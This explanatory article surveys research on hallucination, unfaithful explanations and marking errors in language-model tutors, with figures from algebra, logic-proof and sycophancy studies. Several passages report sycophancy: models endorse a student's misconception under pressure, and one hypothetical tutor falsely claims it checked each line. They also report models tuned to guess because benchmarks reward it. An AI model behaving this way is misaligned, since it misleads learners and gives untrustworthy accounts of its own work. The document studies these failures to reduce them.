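# Hallucination and opaque reasoning in language-model tutors, and what reduces them

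## How language-model tutors work and how their explanations fail

A language-model tutor is a program that teaches by conversation, using a large language model to write the tutor's replies. Students use these programs to get a hint on a homework problem, check a line of algebra, or get a second explanation of something they missed in class. Some use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others use products that companies build for schools with the same models. The replies are fluent and often right, but a wrong reply tends to read just as well as a right one. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Students also cannot see how the model reached its answer, a problem known as *opacity*.

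### The parts of a tutoring chatbot

The core of the program is a language model, which its developer trains on a very large body of text. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of language models in education, lists textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites among the sources. Training adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the program runs the model on the text so far, picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. These steps don't include looking up the answer or checking it.

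A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so two students who ask the same question can get different answers. This variation still matters for the best current models. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%.

The company that builds the tutor places its own instructions ahead of the student's message. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in 2024, includes a sample instruction that casts the model as a math tutor and the user as a ninth-grade algebra student. When the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's take precedence, so a tutor told to give only hints should keep to hints even if the student demands the answer. The October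 2025 version also allows developers and users to override many of the model's defaults (OpenAI, 2025). Such instructions change how the tutor behaves but do not supply facts or methods that the model lacks.

Next, the program copies the problem, the student's attempt and the conversation so far into the model's input as one long sequence of tokens. The model has no other information about the student. If the program leaves out the diagram on the worksheet, the model will write about the problem without it.

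Many models then write intermediate text, a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. A *reasoning model* is one that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought first. The product may show this text to the student, summarise it or hide it. The extra text can improve the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and, in ten trials, answered 2 or 3. Part of the difficulty is that such a model receives the word in chunks, for instance D, EEP, SEE and K, and never as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and reached the right answer, 1. However, a chain of thought may not be a full record of what the model computed, and researchers have found a mismatch even in the addition of two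 small numbers.

An older kind of program, the *rule-based tutor*, uses problems, hints and checks that people write in advance or that the program computes by fixed rules. If the problem is 1/2 + 1/3, the program compares the student's entry with 5/6. If the student types 2/5, it shows a hint written for students who add the tops and then the bottoms. Anyone with access to the program can trace that hint to the rule behind it. The person who wrote the rule may have made a mistake, but every student then sees the same mistake, and one correction removes it. However, a student who tries an unexpected method, or who asks why the rule holds, may get nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator that outputs "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. A language-model tutor can respond to almost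 anything a student types, but it lacks that guarantee.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a factual hallucination, a statement that contradicts what is known about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a claim that Thomas Edison invented the internet. A student could, in principle, catch this error by checking an encyclopedia.

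A *context error* is a hallucination that contradicts the problem set or what the student wrote, even if it contradicts no general fact, so checking an encyclopedia won't help catch it. Suppose a student writes 5/6 and the tutor replies, "You wrote 5/8, so check your denominator." Checking the denominator is sound advice, but the reply misstates what the student wrote. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) draws on a similar distinction, by Huang and colleagues, between hallucinations that conflict with real-world facts and those that conflict with the user's instructions or context. The second kind is especially important in tutoring because so much of a tutor's job is responding to a particular piece of work.

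A *reasoning error* is an invalid step in a solution or explanation, whether or not the final answer is right. A tutor makes one if it expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9. If a later error cancels it out, the final answer will be right, and a check of final answers alone will miss both errors. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, treats such correctness as coincidental, since an invalid method gives no reason to expect a right answer next time. These errors harm a learner more than someone who only wanted the answer, because the learner is supposed to learn the method.

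The last failure is that a tutor can misreport how it reached its answer. A *faithful explanation* reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose a student insists that a wrong solution is right, and the model, which tends to agree with users, marks it correct and adds that it checked each line. If the model marked it correct because the student insisted, its claim about checking is unfaithful, and would be even if the solution were right.

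These categories can overlap in a single line of text. A tutor may state a false theorem midway through a geometry proof, which is a factual hallucination, and then draw a conclusion from it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) examined reasoning models step by step and found that in nearly 70% of hallucination cases, the model had learned the correct fact but the surrounding reasoning led it to a false version. A tutor may therefore define a term correctly when a student asks, yet misuse it four lines into a solution.

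### Correct, plausible and faithful

A good explanation would be mathematically valid, convincing to the student and true to how the model got its answer, but these properties don't always go together. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for solving the task, since such an argument exists independently of any model.

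One fraction can show how the three differ. A student asks a tutor to simplify 16/64, and the tutor correctly answers 1/4. The table pairs some explanations the tutor might give with what might have produced the answer.

| Explanation the tutor gives | What produced the answer | Correct? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide top and bottom by 16." | That division | Yes | Yes | Yes |
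| "Divide top and bottom by 16." | Recall of a familiar fraction from training text | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom." | Deletion of matching digits | No | To many beginners | Yes |
| "Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom." | Division by 16 | No | To many beginners | No |
| "In text, 1/4 usually follows 16/64." | Recall of a familiar fraction from training text | No, it gives no mathematical reason | No | Yes |

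Crossing out the sixes works here by luck. The same trick turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong because 13/34 is already in lowest terms. A student who has heard a teacher talk about "cancelling" may still find the trick persuasive, especially since the final answer here is right.

The first two rows matter most for opacity because their words are identical and only the hidden cause differs, so even a careful reader cannot tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They also argue that better results among users do not establish faithfulness. They imagine a system that displays random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon do better with the system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the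 right answers, but they would learn nothing from the display about how the system decided. By the same argument, a rise in students' test scores would not show that a tutor's explanations are faithful.

For a student learning to simplify fractions, the unfaithful explanation in the second row is about as good as the faithful one in the first. Human teachers, too, recognise 16/64 at sight and then explain it by division. Faithfulness matters when someone treats the explanation as evidence about the tutor. A teacher who reads the division may conclude that the tutor can simplify fractions. The first row gives good grounds for that conclusion, but in the second the tutor may fail on a less familiar fraction such as 34/85. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they propose measuring faithfulness by degrees, for particular tasks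 and kinds of input.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both main stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can get it right only if the training text contained it, preferably more than once. They estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on roughly 20% or more of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. Standard school material appears many times in that text, so this cause should produce fewer errors about the date of a famous battle than about a minor figure in local history.

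The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Like many school exams, most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while *abstention* (declining to answer when unsure) has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this right-or-wrong grading. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

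OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced both. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

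The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only above that threshold. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. The penalty rises to 9 at *t* = 0.9 and falls to zero at *t* = 0, as in an ordinary exam where wrong guesses lose no points.

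A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer would reverse the SimpleQA ranking. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 78 = −56 and o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201. Both would do worse than a model that always abstained, which would score zero. The test had no such penalty, so the figures show how the models answered without one, but not how well either would have followed a stated threshold.

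The rule depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that answers it holds with 75% confidence, for example, are right about 75% of the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves the threshold result on that assumption. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that search a set of documents before they answer, using a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. Training with a fixed penalty gives a model one fixed level of caution. The method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets, and largely preserves its general abilities.

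The rule applies less well to a tutor than to a quiz. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, and a worked solution can go wrong at any step. Suppose each of ten steps has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole solution is right is then about 74%, just under the 0.75 threshold, though each step is well above it. Besides answering or declining, a tutor can ask to see the student's working, or give the steps it is sure of and flag the doubtful one.

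### The learner as a user

Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the real harm it does, which varies with the people who use the system. There is a good case for a high penalty in tutoring. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and an accountant who asks about a rule usually knows the neighbouring rules. A student who asks about fractions has not yet mastered them, and so often lacks the knowledge that would expose an error. Delikoura and colleagues warn that students may mistake fluent language for reliable information, especially when they cannot tell authoritative statements from plausible wrong ones. In experiments with planted errors, learners have missed many of them.

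The error may also outlast the conversation. Haupt, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* that false output can look authoritative to students and reinforce misconceptions. A student who learns to cross out matching digits will use the method again in the next exercise, perhaps with no tutor there to correct it. Haupt and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in technical subjects, whose content rests on principles that people can prove or demonstrate. A student can confirm that 16/64 equals 1/4 without trusting the tutor, by checking that 16 × 4 is 64. A beginner may not think to do this, but a teacher or a second program can do it for them.

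## College algebra dialogues: right answers, wrong steps

Marking only a tutoring program's final answers leaves out most of what a student would read. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) marked the answers of five OpenAI models, then had people play students while two reviewers searched the resulting conversations for mistakes. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right when they only had to solve problems, but only 56.6% of the tutoring conversations were free of error.

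### Marking the final answers

The problems came from Apprentice Tutors, a rule-based tutor for college algebra whose topics include radicals, factoring polynomials and logarithmic equations. The program computes its own solutions, so every problem comes with an answer key. Gupta and colleagues generated five problems of each of 22 types, 110 in all. They showed each model some questions with answers, then asked it to solve new ones step by step and give a final answer. GPT-4 served as a *model judge* (a language model that grades another model's output). It compared each answer with the key and marked it "True" or "False", and people then checked its verdicts.

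| Model | Right final answers, 110 problems | Right final answers, 30 conversations | Error-free conversations, reviewer 1 | Error-free conversations, reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.8% | 86.7% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
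| All five | 85.5% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 55.3% |

The two o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, were newer than GPT-4o, but each solved fewer problems.

The human checkers also found 25 wrong verdicts by the judge, GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues put this at 6.3% of responses, although 25 out of 550 is 4.5%. GPT-4 sometimes treated 2/4 and 0.5 as different answers or had trouble with the multiplication symbol. Gupta and colleagues also contrast the models' scores with the 100% that a rule-based tutor achieves on these problems, but the tutor's own solutions were the answer key, which makes the comparison less impressive.

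### Checking whole conversations

For the tutoring test, evaluators brought 30 problems to each of the five models, for a total of 150 conversations. They began each conversation by asking the model to tutor them on a problem with questions and nudges, without giving the answer. This request was adapted from one that Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, used in a widely cited interview about ChatGPT. The evaluators then responded to the model's hints as a student might.

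Two reviewers independently rated the teaching in each conversation from 1 to 4 on five criteria: clarity, feedback, support suited to the student's needs, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. A total above 10 counted as high quality, and 90% of the conversations passed. The threshold was low, because four ratings of "fair" and one of "good" add up to 11. None of the five criteria directly measures whether the mathematics is right.

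The reviewers judged correctness separately from teaching quality, and counted a conversation as incorrect if it contained any mistake. Both reviewers rated 28 of GPT-4's 30 conversations as high-quality teaching, but on average they found only 14 free of error.

On average across the five models, 133 of 150 conversations ended with the right final answer, but the reviewers passed only 85. So roughly 48 conversations, more than a third of those that ended correctly, contained earlier mistakes that checking only the final answer would have missed.

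The reviewers also found six cases in which the final answer was right despite inaccurate intermediate steps. In four others, the model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct answer, and in three it flagged a correct step as wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that many of the errors on intermediate steps came from differences in form. A model might reject √4 when the expected answer was 2, or treat √3 + √4 and √4 + √3 as different sums. Missing formatting tags also caused problems. A student whose correct step is rejected because of its form may conclude that the algebra was wrong.

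Some of the other problems were teaching failures. In four cases, the model dwelt on basic multiplication when the task called for "slip and slide", a method for factoring quadratics, so the student could find the right factors without practising the method. In another four, the evaluator got the answer from the model by asking yes-or-no questions, although the opening request included an instruction not to give it away.

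These notes give examples of the errors but do not show how common each kind was. They include only 13 outright mistakes in the mathematics or in judging a student's work, whereas about 65 conversations contained at least one error.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. They report 0.85 for teaching quality and 0.82 for correctness, but the correctness figure is too high to fit their own data. The two reviewers' counts of error-free conversations differ by 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for the five models, so the reviewers must have disagreed on at least 18 of the 150 conversations. Even with no further disagreements, kappa would be about 0.76.

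That would still be good agreement overall, but the reviewers' differences affect some comparisons between models. One reviewer found 22 error-free conversations with o1-preview, the most of any model. The other found only 15, far fewer than the 24 they found with GPT-4o. With only 30 conversations per model, the ranking is weak evidence. There is much stronger evidence for the gap between right answers and error-free conversations, since both reviewers found it for every model.

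Gupta and colleagues had evaluators play the students because they did not want to expose real students to wrong guidance. As they acknowledge, real students may use a tutor differently, and a confused beginner could draw out more errors or different ones.

### How small error rates add up

Part of the gap is a matter of arithmetic, because small error rates add up over the messages of a conversation just as they do over the steps of a worked solution. If each tutor message contains an error with probability *e*, independently of the others, then the chance that a conversation of *n* messages is free of error is

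(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Suppose, only for this calculation, that each conversation contains ten tutor messages. Setting (1 − *e*)¹⁰ equal to 0.566 gives an *e* of about 0.055, or errors in 5.5% of messages. A tutor could therefore be right in more than 94% of its messages and still make a mistake in over four conversations out of ten. The estimated error rate would be 10.8% with five messages per conversation and 2.8% with twenty.

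The estimate of 5.5% per message also assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster, because a hard problem or an early mistake can lead to errors in several messages in a row. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer conversations, so the same share of error-free conversations would imply an error rate above 5.5% per message.

At a much lower error rate of 0.14% per message, about 98.6% of ten-message conversations would be free of error. That rate is roughly the share of drafts that human tutors flagged as faulty in the trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). A student who had fifty such conversations over a school year would still have about an even chance of seeing at least one error.

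### Error rates in newer models

OpenAI has since replaced all five models, so the 56.6% figure is historical. Later studies use different material and count different things, so none of the results below directly updates it.

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces KMP-Bench, a test of mathematics tutoring from kindergarten to grade 8. Its 4,600 dialogues average 9.3 exchanges, so ten messages is a plausible length for a tutoring session. The model being tested receives a dialogue up to one of the tutor's turns and writes that turn. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compares the new reply with the original and judges it a win, a tie or a loss. In a sample of 300 cases, it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

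Annotators sorted the 676 DeepSeek-V3 replies that lost the comparison by type of fault. Factual errors (miscalculations, flawed definitions and misjudgements of a student's answer) accounted for 4.8%, or about 32 replies. Bad teaching was far more common. Hints gave away too much or too little in 32.5% of the losing replies, the model didn't follow its instructions in 25.8%, and it avoided the task with a vague question in 23.4%.

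The 4.8% is a share of the losing replies only. DeepSeek-V3 won 84.6% of its comparisons, so 676 losses imply at least 4,390 replies, and the 32 errors are at most about 0.7% of them. The true rate may be higher, because the analysis left out the winning replies and counted each losing reply under only one fault, even if it had two. At a rate of 0.7%, about 93% of ten-message conversations would be free of error. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024 and is no longer a current model.

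*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) covers four newer models: ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote the next tutor reply in existing conversations about mathematics, and an automatic evaluator called FATE scored the replies.

| What the reply had to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the student's mistake | 91.5% (Claude) | 100% (Gemini) |
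| Show where the mistake is | 72.5% (Claude) | 78.0% (Gemini) |
| Give useful guidance | 85.5% (Claude) | 90.5% (DeepSeek) |
| Make clear what to do next | 46.5% (Claude) | 63.5% (Gemini) |

By these scores, the models nearly always detected a mistake but failed to locate it in about a quarter of replies. That is a serious weakness in a tutor, but it is not an error rate, because a reply with only "check your work" fails to locate the mistake without stating anything false.

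The scores also depend on the evaluator. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) notes that automatic scoring on these four points remains difficult. In a 2025 competition to build such evaluators, the best entries scored between about 0.58 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The paper also reports that GPT-5 judged 96.2% of its own replies to students' work to be factually sound. If each reply independently had that chance of being sound, about 68% of ten-reply conversations would have no factual errors.

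Estimated error rates for newer models range from well under 1% of messages to almost 4%. The studies differ in their models, students, judges and definitions of an error, so these estimates are little help in deciding which model is most accurate. Even at the lower rates, a student who uses a tutor regularly could still encounter errors over a term.

### Solving a problem and explaining it

Models have become much better at solving problems than the 2025 algebra scores suggest. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that models have nearly saturated leading physics benchmarks. Experts audited the remaining errors on six of these benchmarks and traced 63% to flaws in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference solutions. A low score on an answer test may therefore reflect errors in the answer key as much as errors by the model.

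A model that solves math problems well does not necessarily tutor well. On KMP-Bench, Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics specialist, and Qwen2.5-72B, its general-purpose counterpart. They gave each model a problem and then two harder follow-ups, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. The specialist scored 83.2% on the last question and the generalist 82.2%. But when writing a tutor's reply, the specialist won only 31.0% of its comparisons, against 68.5% for the generalist.

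Tutoring is also harder in longer conversations, because the student can push back. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, ten of them open-weight (with downloadable parameters), on mathematics, physics and chemistry. The average rate of what they call pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations.

Hazra and colleagues wrote the students' messages to escalate step by step towards a failure, so the 77.8% figure doesn't estimate how often tutoring conversations go wrong in ordinary use. They also count some correct replies as harmful. In one of their examples, a student working on 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2, and an unsafe tutor answers that *x* is 5 and gives the whole derivation. The result shows that a tutor that behaves well in a single exchange may not keep doing so when a student persists, but it doesn't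 show how often the tutor would say something false.

Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, share Gupta and colleagues' concern that an overall score can hide faults within a conversation. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked each turn against up to 12 rules, such as not solving the problem for the student. Models with similar overall scores differed widely on individual rules, and all had the most trouble asking good leading questions and clarifying ambiguous messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge, and agreed with the known answers on 84.4% of test items. Most of the rules concern how a tutor behaves, so the scores don't measure factual accuracy.

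### Diagrams and handwriting

KMP-Bench uses only text, and Gupta and colleagues also gave models the algebra problems in their study as typed text. But much of school mathematics comes with a graph or a drawing. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues presented equivalent mathematics problems as text, as images and as both together. The Qwen-3 models they tested did best with text alone.

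Students' own drawings are harder for a tutor because it has to read the work before it can judge it. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) tested models on images of students' mathematics and found that the models did worse with the work of struggling students and misdiagnosed those students' errors. The students who most need help may therefore get the least reliable replies. An error rate measured on typed algebra may not hold for photographed worksheets.

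### Other subjects

There is little evidence from outside mathematics. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, covered topics from physics and biology to history, literature and economics. They counted "agreeable inaccuracies", in which a tutor affirms a student's false statement or fails to correct it. This is a form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They suspect that training contributes by rewarding encouraging phrases and penalising discouraging ones.

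SocraticLM, a model trained to teach by asking questions, produced 83 such errors in about 135,000 words, or 0.62 per 1,000 words. TutorRL, another tutoring model, produced 9 in about 23,000 words, or 0.39 per 1,000. Both models are small, and a language model played the students. GPT-4.1 counted the errors. The totals combine all subjects, so they don't show whether errors are more common in one subject, such as history, than in another, such as physics.

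Other papers identify kinds of failure but do not establish how often they occur across subjects. *EduWild* (2026) examines chatbots that teachers set up for their own classes and sorts their failures into 29 types. One type is incorrect content, such as when a bot gives the derivative of *x*³ as 3*x* (it is 3*x*²) and confirms the mistake when the student repeats it. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) follows children solving tasks in Scratch, a visual programming language. Its coding scheme covers factual correctness and the diagnosis of errors that do not exist. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what models know about the language skills behind early reading, but it uses isolated questions and so does not measure tutoring.

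Students' reports suggest that errors take a different form when the work involves sources. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analyses 87 comments about hallucination. Nearly a quarter were about citations that were wrong or did not exist, and fabricated information was the next most common complaint. These figures do not measure the share of replies that were wrong, and students could report only the errors they noticed.

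## Judging a student's solution: missed and invented mistakes

Some of the tutors in the algebra study reached the right answer themselves and still marked a student's correct step as wrong. A tutor can solve a problem by any method that works, but to mark a solution it has to work through the student's method and decide whether each line follows from the ones before. It can miss a mistake or invent one.

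Suppose the problem is to solve x² − 6x + 8 = 0. The usual method is to factor the left side into (x − 2)(x − 4), which gives x = 2 or x = 4. The two students below do something else.

| Line | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let x = 3 + u | x² − 4x = 2x − 8 |
| 2 | (3 + u)² − 6(3 + u) + 8 = 0 | x(x − 4) = 2(x − 4) |
| 3 | u² − 1 = 0 | x = 2 |
| 4 | u = 1 or u = −1 | |
| 5 | x = 4 or x = 2 | |

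The first student's method is unusual, but every line is valid. The number 3 lies halfway between the two solutions, so the substitution removes the middle term. A tutor that compares this work with the factored solution will find nothing in common until the last line.

The second student's work looks more familiar but contains a mistake. The student gets from line 2 to line 3 by dividing both sides by x − 4, which loses the solution x = 4 because the divisor is zero there. The mistake is easy to miss because x = 2 does satisfy the equation. If the question had asked only for the smaller solution, the final answer would have been right.

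*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that feedback focus on the main conceptual problem instead of listing every clerical error. It also recommends that a system report when it cannot determine whether a solution is correct.

### Roundabout steps in logic proofs

Propositional logic is convenient for measuring both kinds of marking error. A student proves a conclusion from given premises by applying fixed rules. For example, one rule lets a student who has "if A then C" and "A" write down "C". With only a few rules and premises, a program can work out every valid next step at any point in a proof.

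In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) took 516 unfinished proofs from students' logs, covering 32 problems from a rule-based logic tutor at a US university, and sorted possible next steps into three classes. An optimal step brings the proof one step closer to the conclusion by the shortest route. A valid alternative follows from the earlier lines but does not shorten the route. An incorrect step does not follow, or the student justifies it with the wrong rule or the wrong earlier lines.

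The logs did not record the students' reasoning, so seven models played the student, each proposing a next step with reasons for every unfinished proof. Each model then labelled its own step and wrote feedback on it under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the expert's next step. In the second, it also saw the rule and the lines used to derive that step. In the third, it saw all of this and the feedback from the first condition. The models wrote 10,836 pieces of feedback.

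All seven models recognised optimal steps very well, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99. F1 falls when a model misses optimal steps or labels other steps optimal, and a perfect score is 1. The models did much worse on steps that were not on the shortest route.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% | 67% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% | 70% |
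| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% | 81% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 54.7% | 28.3% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% | 98% |

Adding the two error rates helps separate a tutor's strictness from its skill. A tutor that rejected 40% of steps at random would reject 40% of the valid alternatives and accept 60% of the incorrect steps, for a sum of 100%. Llama was far stricter than Gemini, but its sum is close to the 100% expected from guessing. Llama's figures rest on fewer than 50 cases, however. Even GPT-4.1, which has the lowest sum, rejected more than a third of the valid alternatives.

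Giving the models more information about the expert's solution barely helped. The choice of model explained over 95% of the variation in scores, and the amount of information less than 1%. One likely reason is that the expert's next step shows one good move but does not show whether a different move is valid. The difficulty of the step also did not explain the errors on valid alternatives or incorrect steps.

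In one example, the student has "if not B, then not N" and derives "if B, then not N", calling this the contrapositive. The real contrapositive is "if N, then B". The tutor, which had the expert's full next step, replied, "Great job recognizing that". The student's statement does follow from other lines in the proof, so a tutor that checked only whether the statement was true would have missed the faulty reasoning.

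These rates may not hold for real students. Each model marked only the steps it had proposed itself, so a model that misapplied a rule as the student may have repeated the mistake as the tutor. The models therefore also marked different sets of steps. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are historical.

### Noticing a mistake and locating it

The four commercial models in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* scored 19 to 22.5 percentage points higher at detecting mistakes than at locating them.

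The conversations typically end with a student who is wrong or confused, so a tutor that found fault with everything would score well on noticing mistakes. High scores, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's 100%, therefore do not show that a tutor can tell right work from wrong.

The scores also depend on the model judge, FATE, a small Llama model that the researchers trained for the task. Much of its training data consisted of replies that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and labelled. When tested against known labels ("yes", "to some extent" or "no"), FATE was right 91.8% of the time for noticing mistakes and 80.7% for locating them. Its error rate on locating is about as large as the gap it measured.

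General-purpose models are also unreliable judges of tutoring. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), people who compared pairs of tutor replies prioritized factual accuracy and consistency with the student's answers. Three models given the same task, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the human choices only 58% to 66% of the time.

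Older evidence that does not rely on a model judge shows the same gap. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems in which teachers had marked the first wrong step. Llama 3.1 405B can solve 96.8% of the problems in the source collection, but it located the first wrong step in only 49.9% of the wrong solutions. Picking a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time. Across the six models they tested, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could find the student's mistake.

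### When the student insists

A tutor that finds a mistake may still withdraw the correction if the student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark to measure this form of sycophancy. It has 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One model wrote them and another checked them.

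In each four-turn conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. Kasneci and Kasneci drew the student's wording from fixed templates, with three levels of confidence and three kinds of pressure. They scored only the tutor's second reply. The table gives the share of those replies in which the tutor endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

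| Pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Defends the error with advanced terms that do not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | Says that notes, a textbook or a teacher agree | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Face-saving | Asks the tutor not to say the answer is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models gave in about equally often overall, but to different kinds of pressure. GPT-5.2 gave in most often when economics students asked it to spare their feelings (28.6%), and Claude when chemistry students used jargon (30.2%). Students who sounded more confident did not reliably get more agreement. When students used jargon, for example, Claude gave in most often to those who sounded least sure (27.0%).

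The two models also served as judges, and their verdicts differed on 530 of 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 disputed replies themselves and judged 520 of them sycophantic. They also reviewed 98 replies that neither model had flagged and judged 10 of them sycophantic. If that proportion holds for all the unflagged replies, the true rate of sycophancy is closer to 23% than 14%, though a sample of 98 gives only a rough estimate.

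Whether a tutor is being tactful or giving in is partly a matter of judgement. A tutor may have good reason to soften a correction for a discouraged student, or to follow a teacher's notation. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception standing or makes the correction seriously unclear. However, they did not test the same conversations without pressure, so some of the 14% may be errors that the models would have made anyway. Both models have successors, whose rate could be higher or lower.

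### Checking the solution before replying

One remedy is to separate the marking from the reply. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, had one model check the student's solution and write a verdict. A second model then wrote the reply with that verdict in its input. In terms of probability, this splits the task in two:

P(verdict and reply) = P(verdict, given the student's solution) × P(reply, given the conversation and the verdict).

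Each model has a simpler task than a tutor that does everything at once, and a developer can read the first model's verdict to see where a bad reply came from. But a wrong verdict can cause the second model to give a wrong reply.

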